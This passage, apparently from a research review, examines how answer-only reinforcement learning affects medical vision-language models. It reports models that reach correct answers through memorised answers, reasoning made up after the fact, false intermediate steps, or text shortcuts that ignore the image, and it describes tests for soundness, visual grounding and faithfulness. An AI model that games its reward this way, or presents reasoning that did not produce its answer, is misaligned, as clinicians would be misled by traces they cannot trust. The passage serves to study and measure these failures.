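| Right answers | 49.0% | 53.6% |
| Right answers that the trace supports | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| Right answers that the trace does not support | 1.7% | 6.2% |

Almost all of the gain in accuracy came from answers that their traces did not support. In one example, the reasoning arrived at −11 and the model then gave the correct answer, 10. The share of right answers with a supporting trace peaked at about 51% between steps 20 and 30 and then fell, the same pattern as in the example with guesses and a shortcut. This measure is more lenient than soundness, because a trace full of false statements counts as supporting if it leads to the answer given.

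Results on text-only medical tasks are mixed. *Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made the medical facts in reasoning steps more accurate, by 12.4 points when used alone and by 2.2 points after SFT. Its explanation is that training selects lines of reasoning with fewer factual errors, which is also the argument for rewarding only the answer. However, reasoning can be unsound even when its facts are correct.

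In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026), a supervising model calls on other models for different kinds of clinical evidence and then assigns a validity class. Training it using GRPO with a reward only for the final class raised classification accuracy from 31.4% to 78.6%, but the F1 score for identifying the right evidence fell from 0.353 to 0.184.

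### Memorised answers

A model that has memorized the answer to a training question can earn the full reward without any reasoning. If recalled answers are always right and sound reasoning is right 90% of the time, then in an even mix of the two, recalled answers get an average advantage of +0.23 and soundly reasoned answers get −0.23. This is a realistic risk for medical models because many projects use the same few public datasets, and a model may already have seen a question in pretraining or SFT.

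Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, deliberately created this situation with MedQA, a set of text-only medical exam questions. They chose about 5,000 questions that Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly in at most half of its attempts. They leaked the answers by fine-tuning the model on them, including written reasoning for only 20% of the data so that the model didn't stop reasoning altogether. They then ran reinforcement learning on the same questions.

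Their proposed remedy, HIPPO (Hint-Injected Pairwise Policy Optimization), compares the model's normal reasoning with reasoning it writes when it already has the answer:

1. The model answers a question in the usual way, and the program picks out the outputs with the right answer.
2. The same model answers the question eight more times with the correct answer included in the prompt. These hinted traces serve as examples of reasoning made up to fit a known answer.
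3. A small language model compares each normal trace with the hinted ones, in both orders.
4. A normal trace that wins more than half of its comparisons earns a bonus of 0.25, on top of one point for the answer and one for the format.

The bonus is small, but GRPO's scaling can give it a large effect. If all six outputs are right and three earn the bonus, those three get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. With an answer-only reward, the model would learn nothing from this group. When some of the answers are wrong, correctness still affects the advantages more than the bonus does.

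The table shows accuracy on MedQA and on the genetics questions in GPQA (a set of very difficult science questions), as well as average accuracy across six medical and biological tests.

| Training | MedQA | GPQA genetics | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B as released | 49.4% | 21.9% | 48.2% |
| SFT with leaked answers | 49.5% | 26.6% | 47.4% |
| Then ordinary RL | 61.2% | 25.0% | 53.0% |
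| Then RL with a pointwise reasoning reward | 57.7% | 21.8% | 47.8% |
| Then HIPPO | 61.7% | 32.8% | 55.4% |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average score by 5.6 points, so the leak didn't prevent real gains on other questions. But when Gemini-3.1-Pro compared the models' reasoning behind correct answers on the leaked questions, it rated the reasoning from ordinary reinforcement learning below the SFT model's, and HIPPO's above both.

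On one question, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning gave the right answer with wrong reasoning. The correct choice was Regan-Lowe medium, which laboratories use to grow *Bordetella pertussis*, the bacterium that causes whooping cough. The model chose it but misidentified the bacterium as *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. It then attributed the effects of the whooping cough toxin to a *Pseudomonas* toxin and falsely stated that the medium is used to isolate *Pseudomonas*.

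The pointwise reward, which scores each trace on its own, lost most of the accuracy gain. Lin and colleagues attribute this to weak judges. Of the three small models they tested on scoring single traces, two were right 53% to 54% of the time, barely better than chance, and the third was right 78% of the time. Comparison with a hinted trace is easier because hinted traces tend to have either no flaws or several at once. Pairwise comparison alone wasn't enough to beat ordinary reinforcement learning. A method that compared normal traces with each other averaged 49.9%, and one whose judge also saw reference reasoning averaged 52.4%.

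HIPPO's lead in accuracy is less secure than the averages suggest. It beat ordinary reinforcement learning by only half a point on MedQA and was slightly behind on one health test. About 84% of its 2.4-point average lead came from the two GPQA subsets, genetics and molecular biology. Most of the genetics scores are multiples of 1/64, which would fit a test of 16 questions with four sampled answers each. If so, the 7.8-point lead on genetics amounts to five of the 64 answers.

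The experiment also provides little evidence about how often memorisation harms reasoning in ordinary training. Lin and colleagues leaked the answer to every training question and selected questions the model usually got wrong, which created an unusually strong incentive to recall answers rather than reason. All the models they trained had learned the leaked answers, so the comparison can't separate the leak's harm from any effect of reinforcement learning itself. The SFT model had also just been trained on written reasoning, which may have raised the baseline for the later models. The quality ratings came from a language model, not clinicians.

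## Soundness: whether the steps are true and support the diagnosis

A reasoning trace is sound if its steps are medically true and support the diagnosis. The steps include general statements ("fluid blurs the lower corner of the lung") and statements about the patient ("the lower right corner is blurred"). Together, they must favour the diagnosis over others that could explain the same findings.

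This is a weaker standard than soundness in logic, where a sound argument guarantees its conclusion. A diagnosis is usually a judgement about what is most likely. For the breathless patient, a model might write that the lower right corner is blurred, that fluid is the usual cause, and that effusion is therefore most likely. This reasoning would still be sound if a later scan showed that the diagnosis was wrong and the patient had thickened pleura instead. A model can also reach the right diagnosis through unsound reasoning.

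Soundness also differs from faithfulness. A doctor can judge soundness by reading the trace next to the image, without knowing how the model chose its answer.

Ruling out every other option can be a sound way to answer a multiple-choice question because the possible diagnoses are listed, but clinicians aren't given such a list. *Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reasoning models across the sciences, reports that clinical experts use reasoning traces to look for omitted steps and alternative diagnoses.

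### Right answers with weak reasoning

Pan et al. and Lai et al. rewarded their models only for the answer and the format, so their published outputs show what such training can produce. In the spine MRI example, Pan et al.'s model ruled out the stomach and liver options in a way a clinician would accept, but its reasoning trace doesn't support choosing cord pathology over nerve compression, the closest alternative. The model also wrote that MRI can diagnose stomach ulcers, which doctors normally look for with a camera passed into the stomach.

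The same model's explanation of the CT scan with urinary stones is nearly circular, because it gives stones as evidence of urolithiasis, which is the medical name for having them. The model located the stones only "in the pelvic organs", so a clinician wouldn't know which organ to check. Pan and colleagues wondered whether the model had fitted its explanation to an answer already chosen, but the explanation is equally weak if the model did rely on it. They also found correct answers that followed reasoning that could have led to a different option.

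Urolithiasis (urinary stones) is also the right answer in Lai and colleagues' abdominal CT example. Their model first wrote that the abnormality was "not immediately clear", then that a "large, dense mass" in the right lower abdomen could suggest urolithiasis. Urinary stones look dense on CT, but most are small, and a radiologist would locate one in the kidney, ureter or bladder. A large mass in that area would raise other possibilities, such as an abscess around the appendix or a bowel tumour.

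Neither of those was among the options. The only plausible alternative listed was osteoporosis, and something dense does favour a stone over thinning bones. The argument is therefore enough to answer the exam question, but not to diagnose the patient. Lai and colleagues suspect that models without good examples of medical reasoning fall back on patterns from their general training, which could explain why the version of their model that skipped the reasoning scored higher.

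A false step can also appear in an otherwise good trace. One example in *Breaking Failure Cascades* concerns the microscopic appearance of medulloblastoma, a brain tumour. The model correctly described small, round, densely packed cells, but then added that they can have a "fried-egg" appearance, which is the hallmark of a different tumour, oligodendroglioma. In its last step it returned to the small round cells and answered correctly. The "fried-egg" claim is false, but the other steps support the answer without it.

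In an example from *InfiMed2*, the model answered a question about drug-induced anaemia involving phenytoin, an epilepsy drug. It chose the right option but attributed the anaemia to a functional deficiency of vitamin B12, when phenytoin interferes with folate, a different vitamin. A doctor who acted on this explanation might give the wrong vitamin. The model had not yet been trained with an answer reward, so the reward didn't cause the error. After that training, the model gave both the right option and the right mechanism, but a single pair of outputs can't show that the reward was responsible.

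A model can also reason correctly and then give the wrong answer. On a diagram of the heart, the version trained with the answer reward correctly described where the atrioventricular node lies, then chose the wrong label.

Developers picked all of these examples, so they show which errors occur but not how often.

### Grading against a reference

A clinician who sees the image can check every step, but this takes scarce expert time, which is also why written reasoning is expensive to collect. Clinicians can also disagree about a faint finding. A clinician who sees only the text can check its general medical statements but not its description of the scan. *InfiMed2* leaves expert assessment of its explanations to future work.

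Researchers often compare a trace with a reference rationale, an existing explanation of the right answer. *MedReaMM* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 625 difficult cases from medical journals and case databases, with an average of 2.79 images each. It tested 23 existing models without training any, so its results can't isolate the effect of an answer reward. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, included the main diagnosis among its ten suggestions in 68.0% of cases when diagnoses were matched by standard disease codes.

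Wei and colleagues scored the reasoning of nine models in a separate test. They gave each model the case, the images and the correct diagnosis, and asked it to explain how the evidence led to that diagnosis. GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, compared the explanation with a reference that another language model had extracted from the published case report. Models that explained better also tended to diagnose better, but so did models that had more knowledge of diseases or described images more accurately. Nine models are too few to separate these influences.

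Because the models already have the answer, the test measures how well they can justify a diagnosis. Wei and colleagues themselves call this post-hoc rationalization, and HIPPO uses a similar set-up to generate examples of made-up reasoning. A model could score well and still be unable to reject a rival diagnosis. Asking it to also defend a wrong diagnosis would show whether it argues better for the right one.

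The other tests in *MedReaMM* suggest why accurate observations alone don't make a sound argument. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 79.8 out of 100 for understanding medical images, close to Gemini-2.5-Pro's 81.9, but only 59.7 for knowledge of diseases and 38.9 for diagnosis. Wei and colleagues conclude that seeing a finding helps little if the model doesn't know which diseases cause it.

*OpenMedReason* includes a benchmark of about 1,500 questions that turns each reference into a checklist. GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, writes short questions about what the image shows (perception), general medical facts (knowledge), and the links between evidence and answer (reasoning). For each type $a$, presence measures how many of the checklist items a new trace addresses, and correctness is the share of those that it gets right. The trace's score is proportional to

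$$\sum_{a} \text{Presence}_a \times \text{Correctness}_a$$

Suppose a trace addresses three of four perception items and gets two of those three right. Its perception term is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, the share of all four items it got right. Looking at the two fractions separately helps show whether a trace left out a finding or got it wrong. However, a false statement about something that isn't on the checklist doesn't lower the score. A trace for the breathless patient could include an invented enlarged heart without losing any points, unless one of the items covered the heart.

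The references are based on scientific articles, but language models wrote them. A medical model drafted each trace, given the article's text and the correct answer, and GPT-5-mini then rewrote and checked the draft. A medical error that GPT-5-mini misses can therefore end up in both the reference and the checklist.

Unlike *MedReaMM*, *OpenMedReason* tests a model trained with an answer reward, though only after SFT on written reasoning. The training improved perception, knowledge and reasoning scores, and in paired comparisons the trained model's traces beat the original model's 86.1% of the time. SFT probably accounts for most of the improvement, since it raised answer accuracy on the benchmark from 47.11% to 77.39%, while GRPO added only 1.12 points.

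Some of the improvement may also be specific to the benchmark. Adding SFT examples from the same source as the benchmark raised accuracy on the benchmark by 29 points, but average accuracy by only 1 point on four other familiar tests and 2.5 points on two unfamiliar ones. If the model learned the style of the benchmark's questions, it may also have learned the style of the benchmark's reference traces.

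*InfiMed2* uses a check that needs no reference rationale. The developers took model-written explanations that ended in the right answer, hid the answer, and had a second model infer it from the rest. It succeeded for 94.1% of 704,046 explanations. This tests whether an explanation leads to its answer, although the second model was also given the image and question and could sometimes have answered from those alone. The check can't catch a false step that leads to the right option. The model that blamed vitamin B12 was trained partly on explanations selected this way.

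### Language models as judges of single steps

In *Breaking Failure Cascades*, GPT-5-mini grades the reasoning sentence by sentence, using the image, the question, the right answer and a reference rationale. A sentence is valid if it agrees with the reference or helps to reach the right answer. The researchers included the second criterion because different lines of reasoning can lead to the same diagnosis. But under GPT-5-mini's instructions, naming the right answer can be enough to make a sentence valid.

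The table applies these rules literally to the breathless patient. It assumes that the reference mentions only the blurred corner and the fluid.

| Sentence | Medically true? | Grade under the rules |
|---|---|---|
| "The lower right corner is blurred, which indicates fluid." | Yes | Valid, because it matches the reference |
| "The heart is enlarged, so this is a pleural effusion." | No | Valid, because it names the right answer |
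| "No rib is broken." | Yes | Invalid, because it isn't in the reference and doesn't point to effusion |

The rules could therefore lead GPT-5-mini to fail a sound argument by elimination or pass an invented finding, though it may not always follow them so literally.

The reference rationales can also be weak. Two in the paper describe what the image "likely shows", which suggests they may have been written without seeing it. Another describes the liver on a CT scan as a dark area, although the liver normally looks grey and much brighter than the air-filled lungs. A judge that relies on this reference could approve a false description.

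To check the judge, one medical student graded 355 steps from 100 answers using the same criteria. The student and GPT-5-mini agreed on 84.8% of the steps. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, so a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The kappa was 0.709, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 48% of the steps. By a common convention, a kappa above 0.61 counts as substantial agreement.

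Agreement on whole traces would be lower. If the disagreements are independent, the student and the judge would agree on every step of a four-step trace only about half the time. The student applied the same rules as GPT-5-mini, so the result shows that the judge applies them much as one person did, but not that the rules measure soundness. Wei and colleagues report kappas of 0.68 and 0.79, but these measure agreement on screening cases for *MedReaMM*, not how reliably GPT-5 grades reasoning.

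### The first invalid step

*Breaking Failure Cascades* uses the step grades to study where reasoning first goes wrong. If step $k$ of $K$ is the first invalid one, the first failure point is $k/K$, so a value of 0.25 can mean the first step of four. The researchers graded open-ended answers to questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE and PathVQA. The answers came from four existing models, two general and two medical. The researchers had not trained these models, so the analysis does not test answer rewards.

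Traces whose first invalid step came earlier were more likely to end in a wrong answer. After that step, traces with wrong answers also contained a larger share of invalid steps than traces with right answers. The share was highest when the first invalid step came early.

The researchers interpret this as a cascade, in which an early mistake causes errors in the steps that follow. In one example, a model mistook a CT scan of the upper abdomen for one of the chest. It then reasoned about chest organs and named the lung as the largest organ in the image instead of the liver. This explanation is credible because a model generates each token from the text before it.

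But the correlation doesn't prove that early mistakes cause later ones, because a difficult image could cause both. The grading rules also create part of the correlation, since a step can pass by naming the right answer, while a step that argues for a wrong answer will usually fail. Researchers could test for causation more directly by replacing the first invalid step with a true one and letting the model continue.

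The measure also depends on the length of the trace. The researchers call a first failure early if its value is at most about 0.4, and late if it is above about 0.7. A mistake in the first step therefore counts as early in a four-step trace (0.25), middle in a two-step trace (0.5), and late in a one-step trace (1.0). In a sample of one model's answers, the traces averaged only 3.9 steps.

The researchers also read 300 failed traces themselves. Failures early in a trace typically involved the wrong organ or an assumption about how the laboratory had stained the tissue. In the middle of a trace, models misidentified structures or overlooked disease. Late failures included wrong names, confusion of left and right, and conclusions hedged with phrases such as "consistent with" or "possibly". But radiologists routinely use such phrases, and a hedged conclusion may be the sound one when the evidence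 is unclear.

Many responses with the right answer also contained invalid steps. The researchers trained four base models with GRPO and with their own variant, MRPO, which penalises early invalid steps more heavily when the answer is wrong. Both rewards included the judge's step scores, so this isn't a test of answer-only training either. The table covers the questions that only one of a model's two versions answered correctly.

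| Version and answer | Traces | No invalid step | First failure early | First failure in the middle | First failure late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, right | 1,024 | 597 (58%) | 81 (8%) | 165 (16%) | 181 (18%) |
| GRPO, wrong | 1,167 | 374 (32%) | 206 (18%) | 243 (21%) | 344 (29%) |
| MRPO, right | 1,167 | 646 (55%) | 81 (7%) | 159 (14%) | 281 (24%) |
| MRPO, wrong | 1,024 | 487 (48%) | 89 (9%) | 193 (19%) | 255 (25%) |

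Of the 1,024 cases that only GRPO got right, 427 (42%) had at least one invalid step, as did 521 (45%) of the 1,167 that only MRPO got right. Invalid steps may be rarer in the 4,294 cases that both versions got right, which these rates exclude.

The position of the first invalid step matters less in this table than in the first analysis. With GRPO, the answer was wrong in 72% of traces where the first invalid step came early, 60% where it came in the middle, 66% where it came late, and 39% where there was none. With MRPO, the figures were 52%, 55%, 48% and 43%, in the same order. The choice of questions affects these percentages, because every question in the table has one right and one wrong answer. Still, the answer was more likely to be wrong when any step was invalid, and the risk didn't fall steadily as the first invalid step came later.

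Wrong answers without any invalid step are also common in the table, at 32% for GRPO and 48% for MRPO. The researchers attribute the GRPO cases largely to wording differences between the model's answer and the expected one. For MRPO, they point to models that described a finding correctly but then gave it the wrong name. One model described the spleen's smooth, curved outline and then called its shape "lobulated". The judge may also have missed some errors. Where the reasoning was sound, a reward based only on the final answer would have discouraged it.

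## Visual grounding: whether the answer depends on the image

Researchers test whether an answer is visually grounded by keeping the question fixed, replacing the image and checking whether the answer changes. Reading the trace next to its image isn't enough, because a model may correctly write that the lower right corner of the breathless patient's X-ray is blurred when it might have written the same about any X-ray. If the replacement X-ray shows clear lungs, a grounded model should switch from B (pleural effusion) to D (no abnormality). If the replacement is a plain grey square, the model should decline to answer or do no better than chance.

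### A model trained without images

Interest in such tests grew after a puzzling result in August 2025. *MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu et al., 2025) used GRPO to train one version of Qwen2.5-VL on 16,512 text-only exam questions and another on 115,456 PMC-VQA questions with images. The reward was +1 for a correct answer in the right format and −1 otherwise. The paper tested both versions on six benchmarks with images.

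| Model size | Before training | Trained with images | Trained on text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 49.14% | 52.28% | 53.19% |
| 7 billion parameters | 53.50% | 53.66% | 54.88% |

Huang and colleagues suspect the quality of the machine-generated PMC-VQA questions. The larger model's text-only version also owed its lead entirely to PathVQA, where it scored 9.74 points higher than the image-trained version. The image-trained version averaged about half a point higher on the other five benchmarks.

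Training with images helped surprisingly little on tests of image reading. The text-trained model may have gained medical knowledge while keeping the original model's ability to read images. Alternatively, many test questions may be answerable without the image.

### Replacing the image

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) tested the original 7-billion-parameter model, the text-trained version and the image-trained version on 100 questions from each of PathVQA, PMC-VQA, SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Each version answered every question with the real image, with a grey square ("blank") and with a random image from the same benchmark ("shuffled"). The paper adapted this method from *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), which used blank placeholders with 60 Italian clinical questions.

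Their measures compare accuracy (Acc) and answers ($a$) under these conditions:

- Visual reliance is $\text{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{shuffled}}$.
- Blank drop is $\text{Acc}_{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{blank}}$.
- Image sensitivity is $P(a_{\text{real}} \neq a_{\text{shuffled}})$, the share of answers that change with the image, for better or worse.
- Visual benefit is the share of questions that the model gets right with the real image and wrong with the shuffled one. Visual harm is the share with the opposite pattern. Benefit minus harm equals visual reliance.

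| Version | Accuracy | Visual reliance | Blank drop | Image sensitivity | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5% | 12.7 points | 13.0 points | 48.2% | 26.8% | 14.0% |
| Text-trained | 56.2% | 10.5 points | 11.5 points | 50.0% | 27.0% | 16.5% |
| Image-trained | 58.8% | 10.0 points | 12.5 points | 39.8% | 23.2% | 13.3% |

The image-trained version was more accurate than the original, but its answers changed less often with the image. Zafar and colleagues conclude that rewarding only the answer can improve accuracy while weakening grounding. Results from two of the benchmarks show how differently this can happen:

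| Benchmark | Version | Real image | Blank | Shuffled | Image sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMC-VQA | Original | 50% | 29% | 25% | 63% |
| PMC-VQA | Text-trained | 44% | 30% | 25% | 65% |
| PMC-VQA | Image-trained | 57% | 48% | 44% | 55% |
| VQA-RAD | Original | 54% | 44% | 45% | 43% |
| VQA-RAD | Text-trained | 63% | 51% | 49% | 42% |
| VQA-RAD | Image-trained | 63% | 44% | 46% | 29% |

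On PMC-VQA, the image-trained version beat the original by 7 points with the real image and by 19 points with a blank or shuffled one, so it had become much better at answering without the relevant image. Its training questions also came from PMC-VQA, but favouring that dataset's most common answer letters would probably not be enough to reach the 44% and 48% it scored without the relevant image.

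On VQA-RAD, the image-trained version's sensitivity fell to 29%, but its visual reliance rose from 9 to 17 points. Zafar and colleagues suggest that better text shortcuts could explain the rise. However, they used deterministic decoding, so an answer based only on the text would be the same with both images and would not raise visual reliance.

The model may instead have become less erratic. If all the VQA-RAD questions had yes-or-no answers, every changed answer would go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Benefit would then be half the sum of sensitivity and reliance, and harm would be half their difference. That gives 26% benefit and 17% harm for the original model, and 23% and 6% for the image-trained version. The real image would have helped almost as often as before and misled the model much less often.

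### Descriptions that don't affect the answer

Zafar and colleagues also looked for visual claims in the reasoning traces. They counted observational words, such as "shows", "left" or "irregular", in statements that added something to the question. Their hallucinated visual reasoning rate is

$$P(\text{visual claim and } a_{\text{real}} = a_{\text{shuffled}})$$

This rate was 38% of all responses for the original model, 40% for the text-trained version and 43% for the image-trained one. When the image changed, the answer stayed the same in 54.5%, 53.4% and 60.9% of responses with a visual claim, respectively, and in 51.8%, 50.0% and 60.2% of all responses. Because these shares were similar, a visual claim in the trace was little help in telling whether the answer depended on the image.

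The word "hallucinated" is too strong for some of these cases, because the measure doesn't check whether the claim is true. An accurate description counts as hallucinated if the model gives the same answer with both images.

Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a plain-language summary of the work, describes a clearer failure on a question about whether the liver is normal. When a chest X-ray replaced the abdominal CT scan, the text-trained version noted that chest X-rays are unsuitable for judging the liver but still called the liver normal. The image-trained version responded better in this case, declining to give a definite answer.

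### Did the answer reward weaken grounding?

The experiment doesn't establish that the answer reward reduced the use of images. The accuracy gain is only nine questions out of 400. The fall in image sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance, because it is about 8.5 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. On PathVQA, the text-trained version scored 65% with shuffled images and 56% with the real ones, but the 95% interval for its visual reliance runs from −21 to +5 points. The intervals for the other two versions also include zero.

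An unchanged answer may also be right for both images. If neither X-ray shows a fracture, a model that examines both properly will answer "no" twice.

The text-trained version received the same kind of reward, but its image sensitivity was slightly higher than the original model's. The drop in the image-trained version's sensitivity may therefore come from the PMC-VQA questions rather than from reinforcement learning. Zafar and colleagues did not test a model trained on the same images with a different reward, so they can't separate these causes.

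*From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (Wang, 2026) comes closer to separating them. Wang first trained a 3-billion-parameter model with SFT on 10,000 PMC-VQA questions, then applied answer-only GRPO. On 2,000 other questions, SFT raised accuracy only slightly, from 51.70% to 52.80%, but lowered image sensitivity by 5.6 points (95% interval 3.2 to 8.0). GRPO then barely changed accuracy (52.80% to 52.60%) or visual benefit (26.65% to 26.60%).

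SFT can therefore weaken grounding too. But this was a limited test of GRPO, because the selected model had been trained on only 500 prompts at this stage and its training outputs contained an answer without reasoning.

Before SFT, the model answered two questions about the same figure correctly with the real image and incorrectly with a shuffled image or none. After SFT, its answer to each question did not change across the three conditions. It correctly chose hydrocephalus (a build-up of fluid in the brain) for the first, but chose option A for the second, where the right answer was a Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain extends into the spinal canal.

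*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, a July 2026 follow-up by Zafar, Murali and colleagues, adds a test with no image. The image-trained version still scored 54.8%, close to its 58.8% with the real image. The original scored 34.5%, lower than its 43.5% with a grey square, so it may often have failed to give a usable answer when the image was missing.

The follow-up repeats the March accuracy figures for shuffled images but describes the shuffling differently, saying that the original image was cut into small patches and rearranged. A scan rearranged this way keeps its local textures, so the model may still answer some questions correctly.

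Zafar and colleagues also trained a model with a reward bonus of half a point for changing its answer when the original image was replaced with a similar one that had a different correct answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, and visual harm fell from 14% to 6%. However, shuffling the image changed only about 30% of the model's answers, compared with 48% for the original model. The bonus may teach a narrow kind of sensitivity, and the model also receives it for changing from one wrong answer to another.

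### Why a correct answer may not require looking

GRPO favours using the image only if doing so earns the reward more often than answering from the text alone. If the text is enough to answer the question, using the image brings no extra reward. If the model reads images poorly, answering from the text may even earn the reward more often, and GRPO then discourages using the image.

*Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea outside medicine by training models with GRPO on geometry questions, with every image replaced by a grey square. When tested with real images, a 3-billion-parameter model still achieved 52% of the improvement from ordinary training, and a 7-billion-parameter model achieved 78%. The 3-billion-parameter model gained little when tested without images, so its improvement depended on having real images at test time even though it had trained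 without them. This could help explain the text-only result in *MedVLThinker*.

Ye and colleagues then made questions that require looking at the image. One asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. In a second version of the plot, that point has moved sideways, which changes the answer. Without images, the original model answered such training questions correctly only 0.3% of the time.

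GRPO with a reward for correctness and format raised accuracy on new plots from 42.5% to 87.5%. After the first 30 steps, training with real images had raised accuracy by about 32 points, while training with grey squares had raised it by essentially nothing. When each training prompt included a caption containing the answer, the gain fell to 12 points, although the images and reward stayed the same. An answer reward can therefore teach a model to use images, but this depends on whether the training questions require them. The plots are much simpler than medical scans, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

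A model can learn from a question's text even when the image is missing. *SeePhys Pro* (2026) found that gains from training on blank images shrank as more of the question text was deleted. Learning the answer format didn't fully explain the gains. After a 7-billion-parameter model had largely learned the format, it gained another 21.2 points on one test with normal training and 19.1 with blank training images.

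Developers can choose questions that need the image or add a reward for marking the relevant region with a box.

### More precise replacement tests

Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, avoided the problem of answers that are right for both images. They asked yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, then replaced each X-ray with one from another patient that had either the same label or the opposite label. A perfect model would change none of its answers with same-label replacements and all of them with opposite-label replacements.

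The table gives the share of initially correct answers that changed for four of the eight systems they tested.

| System | Same label | Opposite label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 points |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 points |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

MedGemma and Qwen used the image, but when the correct answer reversed, they repeated about half of the answers they had initially gotten right. Mistral sometimes changed its answer, but hardly more often when the finding changed than when it didn't. Anyone measuring only image sensitivity would have counted those changes as evidence of grounding. LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question.

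A text-only model scored 91.8% on a part of the test where every finding was present, because it usually answered "yes". On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored 50% to 73%. The study measures the grounding problem but doesn't show what the reward contributed, because it doesn't compare any system before and after GRPO.

In *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven VLMs, including Pan and colleagues' GRPO-trained model, on three benchmarks of yes-or-no questions. When they replaced the real image with a random medical image, 61.9% of answers stayed the same. The models' average confidence was slightly higher with the random image (90.1%) than with the real one (87.1%).

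Given how often the models answered "yes" under each condition, unrelated sets of answers would agree about half the time, so the 61.9% agreement is less alarming than it looks. Accuracy also fell from 76.2% with real images to 56.0% with random ones, so the images did affect the answers. The models' high confidence is more worrying, because a user couldn't tell from it that the image is the wrong one.

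### Removing text shortcuts from benchmarks

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) found that four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks, three of them medical, when the images were missing. The models often described images they had never received. The team also trained a 3-billion-parameter text-only model on the text of ReXVQA, a large set of chest X-ray questions. On the held-out test, it outscored the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

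One cleaning method removes any question that at least one of the models being compared answers correctly without its image. With three models, this left about a quarter of the questions in each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA, a set of microscopy questions, fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. But the method also removes questions because of lucky guesses, and three models guessing independently at random would remove about 49% of five-option questions. It may also be more likely to keep questions whose text points to a wrong answer, which could explain why GPT-5.1 scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

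Other developers tried to prevent shortcuts while building their datasets. *NeuroQA* (2026), on brain MRI, balanced "yes" and "no" answers, spread correct answers evenly across the options and removed overly predictable question templates. Its text-only accuracy was 5.1 points above chance, compared with 24.2 points for MedBookVQA and 27.0 for M3D-VQA, two other medical benchmarks. On the multiple-choice questions in *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), which cover CT and MRI, text-only accuracy fell to the 25% expected from guessing.

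Removing shortcuts from the text still leaves those in the image. Wang and colleagues, who built *MedQA-MM*, also looked for visible labels, arrows and medical devices that could give the answer away. If a model diagnoses a lung problem from a chest tube instead of the lung itself, replacing the image may change its answer. The answer would then depend on the image but not on the finding that should justify the diagnosis.

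## Faithfulness: whether the stated reasoning produces the answer

A trace is faithful if its stated reasoning led the model to the answer. Because this is a question of cause and effect, nobody can settle it by reading the trace, even with the image at hand. Researchers instead remove the trace, cut it short or change what it says, while keeping the image and question the same, and check what happens to the answer.

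Suppose a model is given the X-ray of the breathless patient, which shows fluid around the right lung and a heart of normal size. It writes, "The lower right corner is blurred, which indicates fluid around the lung," and correctly chooses B, pleural effusion. But it chooses B for every breathless patient, and it still chooses B when a researcher changes "blurred" to "sharp" in its reasoning. The reasoning is sound but unfaithful, because it doesn't produce the answer.

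The other model writes, "The heart is enlarged, which points to an effusion." When the researcher changes this to "The heart is normal", the model switches to D, no abnormality. Its reasoning is unsound because the heart was never enlarged, but it is faithful because the false finding led to the answer. A doctor can catch this mistake by checking the heart, but couldn't tell from the first model's sound trace that the first model would also diagnose an effusion in a patient with clear lungs.

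An answer-only reward favours using the trace only if this leads to the right answer more often than choosing an answer directly.

### Removing the reasoning

The simplest test is to have a model answer without writing any reasoning. Lai and colleagues trained a version of Med-R1, called No-Thinking-Med-R1, to do this. The table compares its accuracy with that of the version that reasons first. Each figure is an average over eight models, each trained on a different type of image.

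| Test images | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| CT | 66.30% | 72.19% |
| MRI | 71.67% | 74.37% |
| X-ray | 77.73% | 78.37% |
| Ultrasound | 57.31% | 54.43% |
| Skin photographs | 72.33% | 74.73% |
| Retinal photographs | 71.20% | 75.07% |
| Retinal cross-sections (OCT) | 71.96% | 76.59% |
| Microscopy | 70.80% | 74.13% |
| Average | 69.91% | 72.48% |

Reasoning helped only on ultrasound, and only when the models were trained on another type of image. For example, models trained on MRI scored 53.18% on ultrasound with reasoning and 42.86% without it. Models trained on ultrasound got nearly every ultrasound question right either way.

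The results were closer when Lai and colleagues trained on one kind of question and tested on all five. The average was 74.64% with reasoning and 75.22% without. After training on disease diagnosis, the version with reasoning scored higher, 81.64% to 80.07%. Its whole lead came from questions about lesion severity, where it scored 73.85% and the version without reasoning scored 63.76%.

Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to reasoning habits from the model's general training, which can mislead it on medical images. They also observed that its outputs quickly became shorter during training.

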